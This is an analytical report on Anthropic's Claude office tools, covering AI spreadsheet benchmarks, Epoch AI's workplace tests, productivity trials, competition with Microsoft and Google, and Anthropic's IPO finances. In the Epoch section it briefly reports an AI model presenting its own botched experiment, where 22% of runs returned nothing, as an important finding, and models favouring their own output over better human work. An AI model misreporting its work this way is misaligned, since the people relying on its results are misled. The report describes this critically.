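Microsoft reported in September 2025 that Agent Mode in Excel, its AI feature for multi-step spreadsheet work, scored 57.2% on SpreadsheetBench, compared with 71.3% for people. The questions are hard even for people, and many come from users who had already tried and failed to solve the problem.

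Scores have risen since, although the 2026 figures come mostly from companies that sell AI products. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 averaged 87.3% on OpenAI's own set of spreadsheet tasks for a junior investment banking analyst, up from 68.4% for GPT-5.2. Anthropic published a figure from Fundamental Research Labs, a customer that makes the spreadsheet tool Shortcut. The customer's benchmark score rose from 7.29 to 8.08 out of 10 when it switched to Claude Opus 4.6 without changing its prompts.

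None of these figures covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Newer models are probably better at spreadsheets, but these scores may not apply to Claude Sheets. Its performance also depends on the software around the model, including which formulas the software supports and whether the model can check its work before showing it to the user.

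A benchmark like SpreadsheetBench also uses clear requests with known answers, while a request like "Make a hiring budget" is vague and has no known answer. A program can check whether a formula adds up the right rows, but someone at the company has to judge whether the budget should include recruitment fees.

### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

People make a lot of spreadsheet errors. In *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii combined audits of spreadsheets that organizations were using and found that about nine in ten contained at least one error. In an experiment, Brown and Gould (1987) had nine experienced users build three spreadsheets each, and 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors.

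The error rate for individual cells is much lower. *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) found errors in roughly 1% to 2% of the formula cells in 50 spreadsheets. This is compatible with Panko's figure because large spreadsheets have many formulas. If each of *n* formulas independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Formulas | Chance of at least one error |
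|---|---|
| 9, as in the hiring budget | 9% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

These are only rough figures, because errors aren't independent when people copy a bad formula down a whole column. They still show why a small budget can be free of mistakes while a large financial model built with equal care almost certainly has one.

The 87% benchmark score and the audits that found errors in nine out of ten spreadsheets measure different things, so they don't show that AI is already more reliable than people. The benchmark tests an AI on fairly short tasks, while the audits count every spreadsheet with any error at all, including large ones that many people have edited for years. A fair comparison would be to give people and Claude the same request and count the wrong cells in each result.

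Checking a spreadsheet catches only some of its errors. Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked people to find them. Individuals found about 63%, while groups of three found about 83%. A second reader is therefore worth the time for an important budget, whether a person or Claude built it.

### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's staff, whereas most AI tests use tasks that a program can grade. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt and no human help.

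In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to AI. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

They stressed that 65% is still a failure. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean 65% of the job is done, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. A hiring budget could meet nine of ten requirements and still be useless because its total was wrong.

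Epoch published results for six newer models on November 17. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

If the two rounds are comparable, Claude gained 17 points in under a month. The remaining gap could close quickly, though the last few requirements may be the hardest.

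Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can do raises the proportion it fails, so the failures look slightly worse than they are.

Specific mistakes are more useful to an office than the averages. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, a conclusion that would have been wrong even if every calculation had been right. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered graphic, while a human designer made a simple chart.

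In November the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Asking Claude to review a plan it wrote is therefore a weak check, especially of whether the plan is any good.

Epoch's test is small and comes from one unusual employer. It also required the models to work alone, whereas people can correct Claude's work in Sheets and Whiteboards while it is working, so the test is better evidence about whether a manager can delegate a whole task than about whether Claude can help a team with one.

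### Other tests of professional work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best AI met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These rates are low partly because many of the projects involve video, audio or 3D design, which have little to do with meeting notes and budgets.

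GDPx, a 206-task benchmark released in November 2026, is closer to office work because it includes finance and law, though it also covers fields such as chip design and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first. In Epoch's test, however, Fable 5.2 was well ahead of Astra. A company choosing between the two models would learn more by trying both on a few of its own tasks than from either ranking.

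Kan and colleagues also called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive" and argued that its price is already too high for many tasks. Tidying up meeting notes may be one of them, particularly for an Enterprise customer that pays for all its usage.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work and had early access to Fable 5.2, praised the model more highly than its test scores might suggest. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judged it as good as human experts at many computer tasks but well behind them in parts of others. He added that the gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come mainly from simple errors or made-up facts.

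This would change what people need to check. They can find a missing row by clicking on a total, but they can't tell that way whether the budget was built around the wrong question. As simple errors become rarer, more of the checking will fall to people who know the subject well.

### Time saved: reports and measurements

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the product most similar to Claude's office tools that large field trials have tested. It puts an AI assistant into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. The trials used models from 2023 to early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

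The strongest study is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025). The researchers followed 7,137 employees at 66 companies for six months and chose at random who got Copilot, so differences between the groups probably came from the tool. Some of the researchers worked at Microsoft, but the team measured how people spent their time from activity in the software instead of relying on impressions.

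The UK government ran several trials of Copilot. The Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024 and asked them how much time it saved. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed users and non-users. The Department for Business and Trade collected diaries from staff and watched some of them do set tasks with and without Copilot.

| Trial | Kind of evidence | Result |
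|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Measured | People who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email |
| Government Digital Service | Self-reported | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Self-reported | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade, diaries | Self-reported | Time saved on most tasks, including data analysis |
| Department for Business and Trade, observed tasks | Measured | Faster and better summaries; faster but worse slides; slower and less accurate Excel analysis |

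The last two rows come from the same department in the same period. Staff believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but those the department observed using it in Excel took longer and made more mistakes. Few people took part in the observed tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The finding is still the most relevant warning for Claude Sheets, because users who feel faster may have no reason to look for errors.

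Programmers have misjudged their speed in the same way. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterward thought it had made them 20% faster. METR's later data suggests that newer tools do speed programmers up, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust anyone's estimate of their own time savings, including the civil servants' 26 minutes.

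Dillon and colleagues found that people saved two hours a week on email, but detected no change in how much work they did or what kind. Time spent in meetings didn't change significantly either. A plausible reason is that one person can answer email faster without consulting anyone, but a team has to agree to hold shorter meetings or invite fewer people.

Claude Meetings may save the person who used to write the notes half an hour, but an hour-long meeting of eight people still takes eight hours of the company's time. Letting three of them skip the call and read the notes would save more, though that is sensible only if the notes are reliable.

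The main figure for more recent use of Claude is an estimate. Anthropic asked Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken people without AI, then compared this with the time they took with Claude. Work that would have taken about 90 minutes was roughly 80% faster with Claude, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*.

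This figure was neither measured nor reported by users, and it leaves out the time people spend checking the result after the conversation ends. An 80% saving would cut a 90-minute task to 18 minutes. If the user then spent 30 minutes checking, the task would take 48 minutes, which is still an excellent saving of 47%. If the task were a budget that needed an hour of checking, the saving would be only 12 minutes.

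Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of late-2026 models in ordinary offices yet. Such a trial would probably find larger time savings than the Copilot studies did, because the models have improved so much, but nobody knows how much larger.

### How many people use AI at work, and whether companies profit

Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53% of US employees in the third quarter of 2026 said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. Many teams that get Claude Meetings by default will therefore include people who rarely or never use AI and may not know that AI-written action items can be wrong.

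AI has been slower to affect profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, compared with 39% in its 2025 survey.

The time savings may be real even if they don't appear in this year's profit. An employee who saves two hours on email may use them for better work or go home on time. In the Copilot study, people worked less outside regular hours. Companies also have to pay for the AI, and many will need to reorganize work before they benefit.

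Another explanation, suggested by Hong and colleagues, is that work at 65% of the required standard still needs a person to find and fix every mistake. On this view, the benefits should arrive suddenly for each task, once AI is reliable enough that nobody has to redo its work. Epoch's charts are an early example. Routine meeting notes could be next, since a small mistake in them usually does little harm.

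### Documents that nobody uses

Forlini warned that the new tools could "burn tokens on AI-generated materials that never get used". AI companies measure usage in tokens, which are small pieces of text, so customers on metered billing would pay for the unused material.

Anyone on a Claude Meetings call can request a document with a single sentence, and by the end there may be a plan, a whiteboard, a recap and a page of notes that all cover the same discussion. Claude may need only a minute to write the plan, but if six colleagues each spend ten minutes reading it, that takes an hour of staff time.

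Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University have studied "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful, so the recipient has to repair it. In their survey of 1,150 US employees, 40% had received workslop in the previous month (Niederhoffer, Kellerman, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*). Recipients reported spending nearly two hours on each incident, and 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy afterward.

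These figures are self-reported, and the METR trial is a reason to be careful with self-reports, even those that make AI look bad. Recipients had to guess that a document came from AI, so they may have blamed AI for a colleague's poor writing or failed to notice its help with good documents. BetterUp also sells services to companies that worry about how their employees work.

Offices produced plenty of unread reports before AI, but a 20-page report used to take days to write, which discouraged people from writing one without a reason. Claude saves the writer most of that time, but the report still takes just as long to read.

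Supporters of the tools could answer that models have improved a great deal since the 2025 survey, and that office workers will gain as programmers have. The rise in Claude's score on Epoch's tasks supports the first claim. Better models should produce fewer documents that need repair, but improving a document doesn't make it necessary, and readers may take longer to notice that a well-written document is unnecessary.

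Shared editing could help, because colleagues who watch Claude draft a plan can correct it before anyone else receives it. It could also make things worse if everyone assumes somebody else has read the draft. A team can deal with this by choosing one person per document to read all of it and decide whether to share it, and it probably doesn't need a document that nobody wants to do this for.

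## Competition with Microsoft, Google and makers of specialized apps

Microsoft and Google sell the two leading office suites. They also own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing power, help sell Claude and buy Claude for their own use. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the stock market listing that these two companies and Amazon "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*.

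### What Microsoft and Google own, supply and buy

The spending figures in the table are from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the comparison with revenue is from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) covers the purchases of Claude.

| | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in Anthropic | Probably about 1% | 13.7%, projected for after the listing |
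| Least Anthropic must spend on its cloud | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Average per year | $6.7 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Yearly spending compared with the company's revenue | 2.1% | 4.1% (of revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent) |
| Buys Claude for its own use or products | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft invested $5 billion in Anthropic in November 2025, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026). *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the investment at "up to" $5 billion, part of which arrived in a February 2026 funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. If Microsoft had paid all $5 billion at that valuation, it would have owned an estimated 1.3% of Anthropic, and later share sales would have reduced that stake.

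Microsoft and Google disclose little about these ties. Cape Fear Advisors found that neither Microsoft nor Alphabet names Anthropic in its 2026 filings with the US securities regulator, and that Alphabet refers only to "a private company". But when Microsoft presented its results in July, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, mentioned a $3.2 billion gain on the Anthropic investment, according to *微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元* (陆, 2026).

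Google's stake is much larger but gives it little control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. The co-founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust chooses most of the board, so Google couldn't vote to stop Claude Sheets.

Google has some financial influence over Anthropic. In March 2026 it bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more, Zinner reported. Anthropic has to meet revenue targets to get some of this money on time, but it blacked out the targets in the published contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Higher sales make it easier for Anthropic to get Google's funding, even if some of those sales come at the expense of Google's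 own office suite.

Microsoft also uses Claude in its own products. It added Claude models to Copilot in September 2025, first in a research tool and a tool for building custom assistants. In March 2026 it announced Copilot Cowork, which uses the technology behind Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Someone who asks Copilot to prepare a report may therefore be using Claude without an Anthropic account.

The cloud companies also bring Anthropic many of its customers. EconoTimes reported that 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, which bill customers and keep a fee.

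### Who gains if Claude's office tools succeed

As a shareholder, Google would gain far more than Microsoft from a rise in Anthropic's value. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Forlini mentioned before the listing, Google's projected stake would be worth about $190 billion. A 10% rise would then be worth $19 billion to Google and less than $2 billion to Microsoft.

Microsoft also has more to lose. Its productivity division, which includes LinkedIn and business software as well as Office, had revenue of $37.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $151 billion a year at that rate. If competition from Claude cut the division's revenue by 4.4%, the loss would equal Microsoft's average yearly revenue from Anthropic's cloud contract. The lost profit would probably exceed the profit from the contract, since running data centers costs more than selling another Office subscription.

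The cloud contract also gives Microsoft little reason to compete less aggressively with Anthropic. Anthropic owes the contract's minimum whether or not its office tools succeed, unless Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver the capacity. Microsoft would have to worry only if Anthropic did so badly that it couldn't pay.

Microsoft has managed a similar conflict with OpenAI, of which it owns about 27%. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or about 11%, of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI also sells ChatGPT to the companies that Microsoft wants as Copilot customers. Microsoft seems willing to compete with a company it partly owns, as long as that company pays it for computing.

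### How the tools compare

The entries for Microsoft, Google and OpenAI cover main features they had released by early 2026, and each may have added more since.

| | Claude | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini in Google Workspace | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Joins as a visible participant | Built into Teams | Built into Google Meet | Records from the user's device without joining |
| Document work | Drafts in Claude during a call; the team edits there | Shared notes during Teams calls; drafting in Word and PowerPoint | Notes saved to Google Docs; drafting in Docs and Slides | Drafting and editing in ChatGPT |
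| Spreadsheets | Claude Sheets; add-ins for Excel and Google's apps | Excel | Google Sheets | Makes and analyzes files; add-in for Excel |
| Whiteboards | Claude Whiteboards | Microsoft Whiteboard | Google closed its own, Jamboard, in 2024 | No well-known equivalent |
| Call platforms | Google Meet only | Teams | Google Meet | Any call the device can record |
| How companies pay | Claude subscription, from $20 a person a month on Team | Copilot license on top of Microsoft 365 | Included in most business plans | ChatGPT subscription |

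Microsoft launched Copilot for businesses in 2023 at $30 a person a month, on top of the price of the Office apps, and later added a cheaper version for smaller companies. Google sold Gemini separately at first, but in January 2025 it included Gemini in its business plans and raised their prices, so customers now pay for it whether they use it or not.

Anthropic offered several of these functions later than its competitors. Simons described Claude Meetings as following Google and Microsoft. A company that pays for Copilot, holds its calls on Teams and keeps its files in Microsoft's cloud already has an assistant that can take notes and look up last year's event budget.

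Claude's main advantage is for companies that use software from many suppliers. Suppose the event team meets on Google Meet, tracks customers in Salesforce and keeps its accounts in NetSuite. Claude can reach all of these through connectors, and Anthropic has no suite of its own that it would prefer the team to use. Microsoft's and Google's assistants also connect to outside software, but they are most useful to people who already keep their work in those companies' apps.

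ChatGPT is probably Claude's closest competitor on this point, since OpenAI doesn't own an established office suite either. A company choosing between them should check which one works with its existing applications, because it makes little sense to switch accounting software to suit an AI assistant.

### Working inside Google's call service

Claude Meetings works only on Google Meet for now, so most companies that can use it already pay for Google Workspace, and many of them have Gemini's notetaker at no extra cost. Anthropic has to persuade those companies to pay for a second notetaker.

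A team that only wants a meeting summary should probably use the notetaker it already has, because notes alone are unlikely to justify Claude's cost. Claude's stronger selling points are the documents and whiteboards it makes during a call and its access to other companies' apps.

Anthropic also depends on Google to keep letting Claude into calls. The three large call services treat outside notetakers differently:

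- On Google Meet, hosts can require people from outside the organization to ask before joining, which also lets them turn away a bot.
- Microsoft announced in early 2026 that Teams would label suspected outside bots in the waiting room, so that the organizer could decide whether to admit them.
- Zoom began in March 2026 to require that an app joining another company's call act for an authorized user who is also on the call.

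Rules like these help people keep out unwanted recorders, but they affect only tools that join the meeting openly. A waiting room can stop Claude but not Granola or ChatGPT's record mode, which run on the user's device.

Google has good reasons not to block Claude. Blocking it would harm a company in which Google holds a large stake, and could attract regulators' attention. After Slack complained about Teams, Microsoft promised the European Commission in 2025 to sell versions of its office suite without Teams at a lower price.

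Google can favor Gemini in its calls without banning Claude, and this is a greater risk to Anthropic than a ban. It can put Gemini's notetaker one click away in every call, while Claude's users have to connect a calendar and choose their meetings on another website. It can also give Gemini features that outside developers can't match, because it controls the call.

Supporting Zoom and Teams would make Anthropic less dependent on Google, but Anthropic would then also have to follow the rules of Zoom and Microsoft, which sell meeting assistants too.

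### Partners that Claude partly replaces

Smaller software companies have a similar problem with Anthropic. They want Claude's users as customers, but Claude now does part of what their products do.

Asana, monday.com and Smartsheet are probably the safest. They help companies keep track of work over months, with deadlines, approvals and reports for managers. Claude can turn a conversation into a list of tasks, but a company with 40 projects still needs somewhere to see which are late. A list exported from Claude gives these programs more work to track. Airtable is somewhat more exposed, since some of its customers may need only a simple tracker in Claude Sheets.

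Miro and Lucid face a greater threat. A team that used to brainstorm in Miro can now do so in Claude Whiteboards and move the board to Miro later, if it needs Miro's features at all. If only two of eight colleagues ever open the finished board in Miro, their employer may question why it pays for Miro accounts for the other six.

Makers of specialized whiteboards benefited when Google closed Jamboard and directed its customers to Miro, Lucid's whiteboard and FigJam, a board made by the design company Figma. Anthropic also directs people to Miro and Lucid, but only after giving them its own whiteboard.

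Notetaking apps have the weakest position. Otter and Fireflies.ai built their businesses on joining calls and transcribing them, which Claude now does itself. Under Anthropic's plan, they will receive Claude's transcripts instead. They would have to earn their money from what they do with those transcripts, such as searching years of calls or updating customer records.

Gong sells much more than transcripts. It analyzes sales calls to help managers coach their staff and predict which deals will close. Gong might welcome another source of transcripts, particularly for calls that its own recorder missed. Granola falls between Gong and apps that mainly sell transcripts, because its users write their own notes during a call and the software fills them out.

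So far, the clearest response from these companies has been to build apps that open inside Claude, as Asana and monday.com did. This makes sense for each company individually, because a customer who works in Claude all day will prefer a project tracker that opens there. But if every tracker opens in Claude, customers may care less about which one they have, and switching becomes easier.

A partner can also limit what it gives Claude, as Tactiq does by withholding full transcripts on its cheaper plans. More companies may do this if they find that customers use their software only as storage for Claude to search.

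### What Microsoft's share price shows

Microsoft's shares fell more than 3% at one point on November 10 and closed down 2.2%, 凤凰网 reported. International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026) and Forlini linked the fall to Anthropic's news. An hour into trading the next day, the shares were down another 2.2%, according to 每日经济新闻's *微软股价在上一交易日收跌2.2%后再跌2.2%* (2026). That brought the total fall to just over 4%.

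The news probably contributed to Microsoft's fall on the morning of November 11. 凤凰网 described a sudden drop after investors heard it. 每日经济新闻 reported gains for cloud and storage companies the same day, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was up 20%, so Microsoft's fall was not part of a general retreat from AI.

But those companies are a poor comparison for Office. They sell the computing power and storage that AI needs, so news that hurts a software company can help them, and CoreWeave had just reported strong results. Other makers of office and business software would be a better comparison. If their shares fell as much as Microsoft's, investors were worried about software in general, and Claude Sheets may have had little to do with it.

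Anthropic also announced the price range for its shares on November 10. Some investors may have sold Microsoft shares to buy them, which would have lowered Microsoft's share price even if nobody was worried about Excel.

The 2.2% fall in Microsoft's shares in November 2026 was small compared with their moves earlier that year. They lost 15% between June 1 and July 29, partly because investors feared disruption from AI, then rose about 9% in one evening after the company's quarterly results. Bill Ackman, founder of the investment firm Pershing Square, remained optimistic about Microsoft after the November fall (东方财富网's *Anthropic新品引发微软股价下跌 但阿克曼仍看好其前景* (2026)).

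Investors reacted much more strongly in early February 2026, after Anthropic released plugins for Claude Cowork, including one for legal work. Shares in many software and data companies fell. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost more than a tenth of its value in one day. Investors worried that companies would need fewer software subscriptions if an AI could do the work.

Microsoft's later results give some idea of whether that worry was justified. In the quarter from April to June, its productivity division grew by 14% from a year earlier. Huamani (2026) reported in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* that Microsoft 365 Copilot had passed 30 million paid seats, twice the number Microsoft had given in January. Large companies often sign contracts for several years, so lost customers might not affect revenue until 2027 or later. Still, a company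 that was losing customers quickly wouldn't usually double its sales of an optional add-on.

### Could Claude replace Office?

Anthropic doesn't yet claim that its office tools can compete with Microsoft's and Google's. Nicholas Lin, the product lead, called Sheets fairly basic and said that the two companies' products have their place, especially for complex work in large companies. He added that Anthropic hopes to show entirely new ways of working in Claude.

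The best argument that Office is in danger is that people may start their work in Claude instead. For 30 years, someone who needed a budget opened Excel. If they now ask Claude for one, and colleagues can edit it there, many small budgets and trackers may never become Excel files. International Business Times considered this a bigger change than the spreadsheet itself. New companies are the most likely to work this way, because they have no old workbooks to move.

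Copilot's sales can support this argument too. Microsoft said in January that Microsoft 365 had more than 450 million paid business seats, so 30 million Copilot seats is less than 7% of them. Most people who use Office at work don't have Microsoft's full AI assistant, and Anthropic could reach them first.

The arguments for staying with Microsoft are mostly about macros and file formats. Many companies have Excel workbooks with macros, small programs that automate tasks such as closing the month's accounts. Excel saves these workbooks in a different format from the .xlsx files that Claude Sheets exports, so a workbook that depends on macros has to stay in Excel. Banks, auditors and lawyers also expect files in Microsoft's formats, and a company that stops using Word can't easily make the law firm on the other side of a contract do the same.

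Compliance is another obstacle. Microsoft and Google have spent years building tools to archive documents, preserve them for lawsuits and prove to regulators who opened them. Anthropic offers some of these tools to Enterprise customers, but it is unclear how many of them cover Meetings. A regulated company would take a risk by moving its records to a product that is a few weeks old.

A company with 100 employees that already uses Microsoft 365 would pay another $24,000 a year for Claude Team, at $20 per employee per month. To save money on Office, it would have to cancel Microsoft 365, which also provides its email, calendars, video calls and file storage. Claude doesn't replace most of these, so the company would almost certainly pay for both.

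Claude competes much more directly with Copilot than with Office. Both assistants take notes and draft spreadsheets, so a company that pays for Claude would find it hard to justify paying for Copilot as well. Claude may therefore threaten Copilot's sales well before it threatens Office's. Over time, it could also slightly reduce Office revenue if companies move employees who rarely open Excel to Microsoft's cheaper plans.

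Microsoft can limit the damage from Anthropic's office tools by selling Claude inside Copilot. Microsoft then pays Anthropic for the model but keeps the customer and the subscription. Anthropic earns money either way, though through Copilot it probably earns less and learns less about how people work. Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards give people a reason to come to Anthropic directly.

The first evidence favors Microsoft. A week after the launch, The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* described internal Microsoft figures on the use of Claude inside Office apps. But these figures cover Anthropic's add-ins, and Microsoft presumably can't count the budgets people make in Claude Sheets. Someone who stopped using Claude in Excel because they had moved their budget to Claude Sheets would appear in Microsoft's data as a loss for Anthropic.

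## The launch and Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic presented its office tools on the first day of the roadshow for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. A roadshow is a round of meetings where a company pitches its shares to large investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq nine days after the launch. In Fortune, Forlini described the tools as an important part of Anthropic's effort to broaden its paying customer base before the IPO. Bloomberg also reported, in a story in Deccan Chronicle, that Anthropic was trying to win over a wider mix of business professionals as the listing approached.

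Anthropic clearly needs customers beyond programmers, but it is harder to show that it launched the tools to help sell its shares, and harder still to show that the launch affected the share price.

### Vora's argument

Vora argued at the event that office workers should now get the benefits that programmers had enjoyed "for over a year", such as handing Claude a whole task.

This argument is attractive to investors because far more people work in offices than write software. Forlini thought the idea could "energize the IPO" and raise the share price.

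But office workers may bring in less money per person. A programming job can keep Claude busy for hours, and customers on metered billing pay for all of that work. Meeting notes or a small budget probably cost a tiny fraction as much. Programmers can also test a program by running it, but a manager has to read a plan to judge it, which limits how many tasks a manager can delegate in a day.

### Revenue, losses and the slowdown

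Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The table uses figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The growth rate and loss for the first quarter were calculated from other totals in Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

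| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | About 132% | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | About 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | About 47% | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in dollars, not just as a percentage, which naturally falls as a company gets bigger. Quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third.

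Price cuts and discounts explain part of this. Nolan reported that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also blamed a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

Customers had been complaining about cost since at least June, when an early Anthropic investor said companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Some may decide they don't need the best model. Miles Clements of Accel, which has invested close to $1 billion in Anthropic, said that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier", according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*. If he is right, Anthropic needs to offer something besides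 the best model, such as a place where teams keep their documents and budgets.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives two main causes for the operating loss. Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

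The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from an accounting rule about convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $100 this way and the shares that the investor could take are later worth $150, the company records a $50 loss, although it has paid out no money. Anthropic's loss was so large because the company's value had risen. The same effect accounted for most of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year, when its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

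Anthropic's spending commitments, about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades and nearly all for computing, are a more serious problem than its net loss. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) contrasted these obligations with the freedom of Anthropic's customers, many of whom can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It wrote in the filing that, to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

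### Coding and a few large customers

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and most of the rest came from subscriptions. This split doesn't show how much customers spent on coding.

Other evidence suggests that much of Anthropic's revenue came from coding. In an analyst note written before the public filing, PitchBook estimated that Claude Code alone brought in $2.5 billion a year and had 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies. PitchBook considered this a strength, because companies build Claude Code into their systems and can't easily replace it. It also considered it a risk, because if spending on coding levels off, Anthropic's revenue could suffer before its other products are big enough to make up for it.

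Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 量子位's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. That is about $550 million each. Some investors have guessed that they are the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. That would be awkward for Anthropic, because both also offer its competitors' models and Microsoft owns GitHub. The guess is unconfirmed, and each customer's share may have fallen since 2025 as Anthropic's revenue grew.

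Anthropic has many other large customers. More than 1,900 each brought in at least $1 million in the year to the end of September, and about 250 of those brought in at least $10 million. Rijo also reported "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much.

Anthropic's total quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold over the same year. If its retention figure covers all customers and compares the same quarters, customers it already had a year earlier accounted for nearly three-quarters of its third-quarter revenue. They can't increase their spending ninefold every year, so Anthropic has good reason to look for new customers.

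### How much office subscriptions could add

Sheets, Whiteboards and Meetings have no separate price during the beta, so they can raise revenue only if they bring in subscribers or increase usage.

| New Claude Team members | Added revenue per quarter, at $20 a month each | Compared with third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $60 million | 0.4% |
| 10 million | $600 million | 3.5% |
| 30 million | $1.8 billion | 10.6% |

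Anthropic would need 10 million new Team members to make up for the price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters. Microsoft took almost three years to sell 30 million Copilot seats, even though it already had hundreds of millions of Office users.

Enterprise customers could add more revenue, since they pay for usage on top of each seat. A company that has Claude look up figures in every meeting would spend more than one that only drafts emails with it. Even so, the tools probably couldn't have noticeably changed Anthropic's revenue before the end of 2026, so investors who cared about them in November were counting on revenue in later years.

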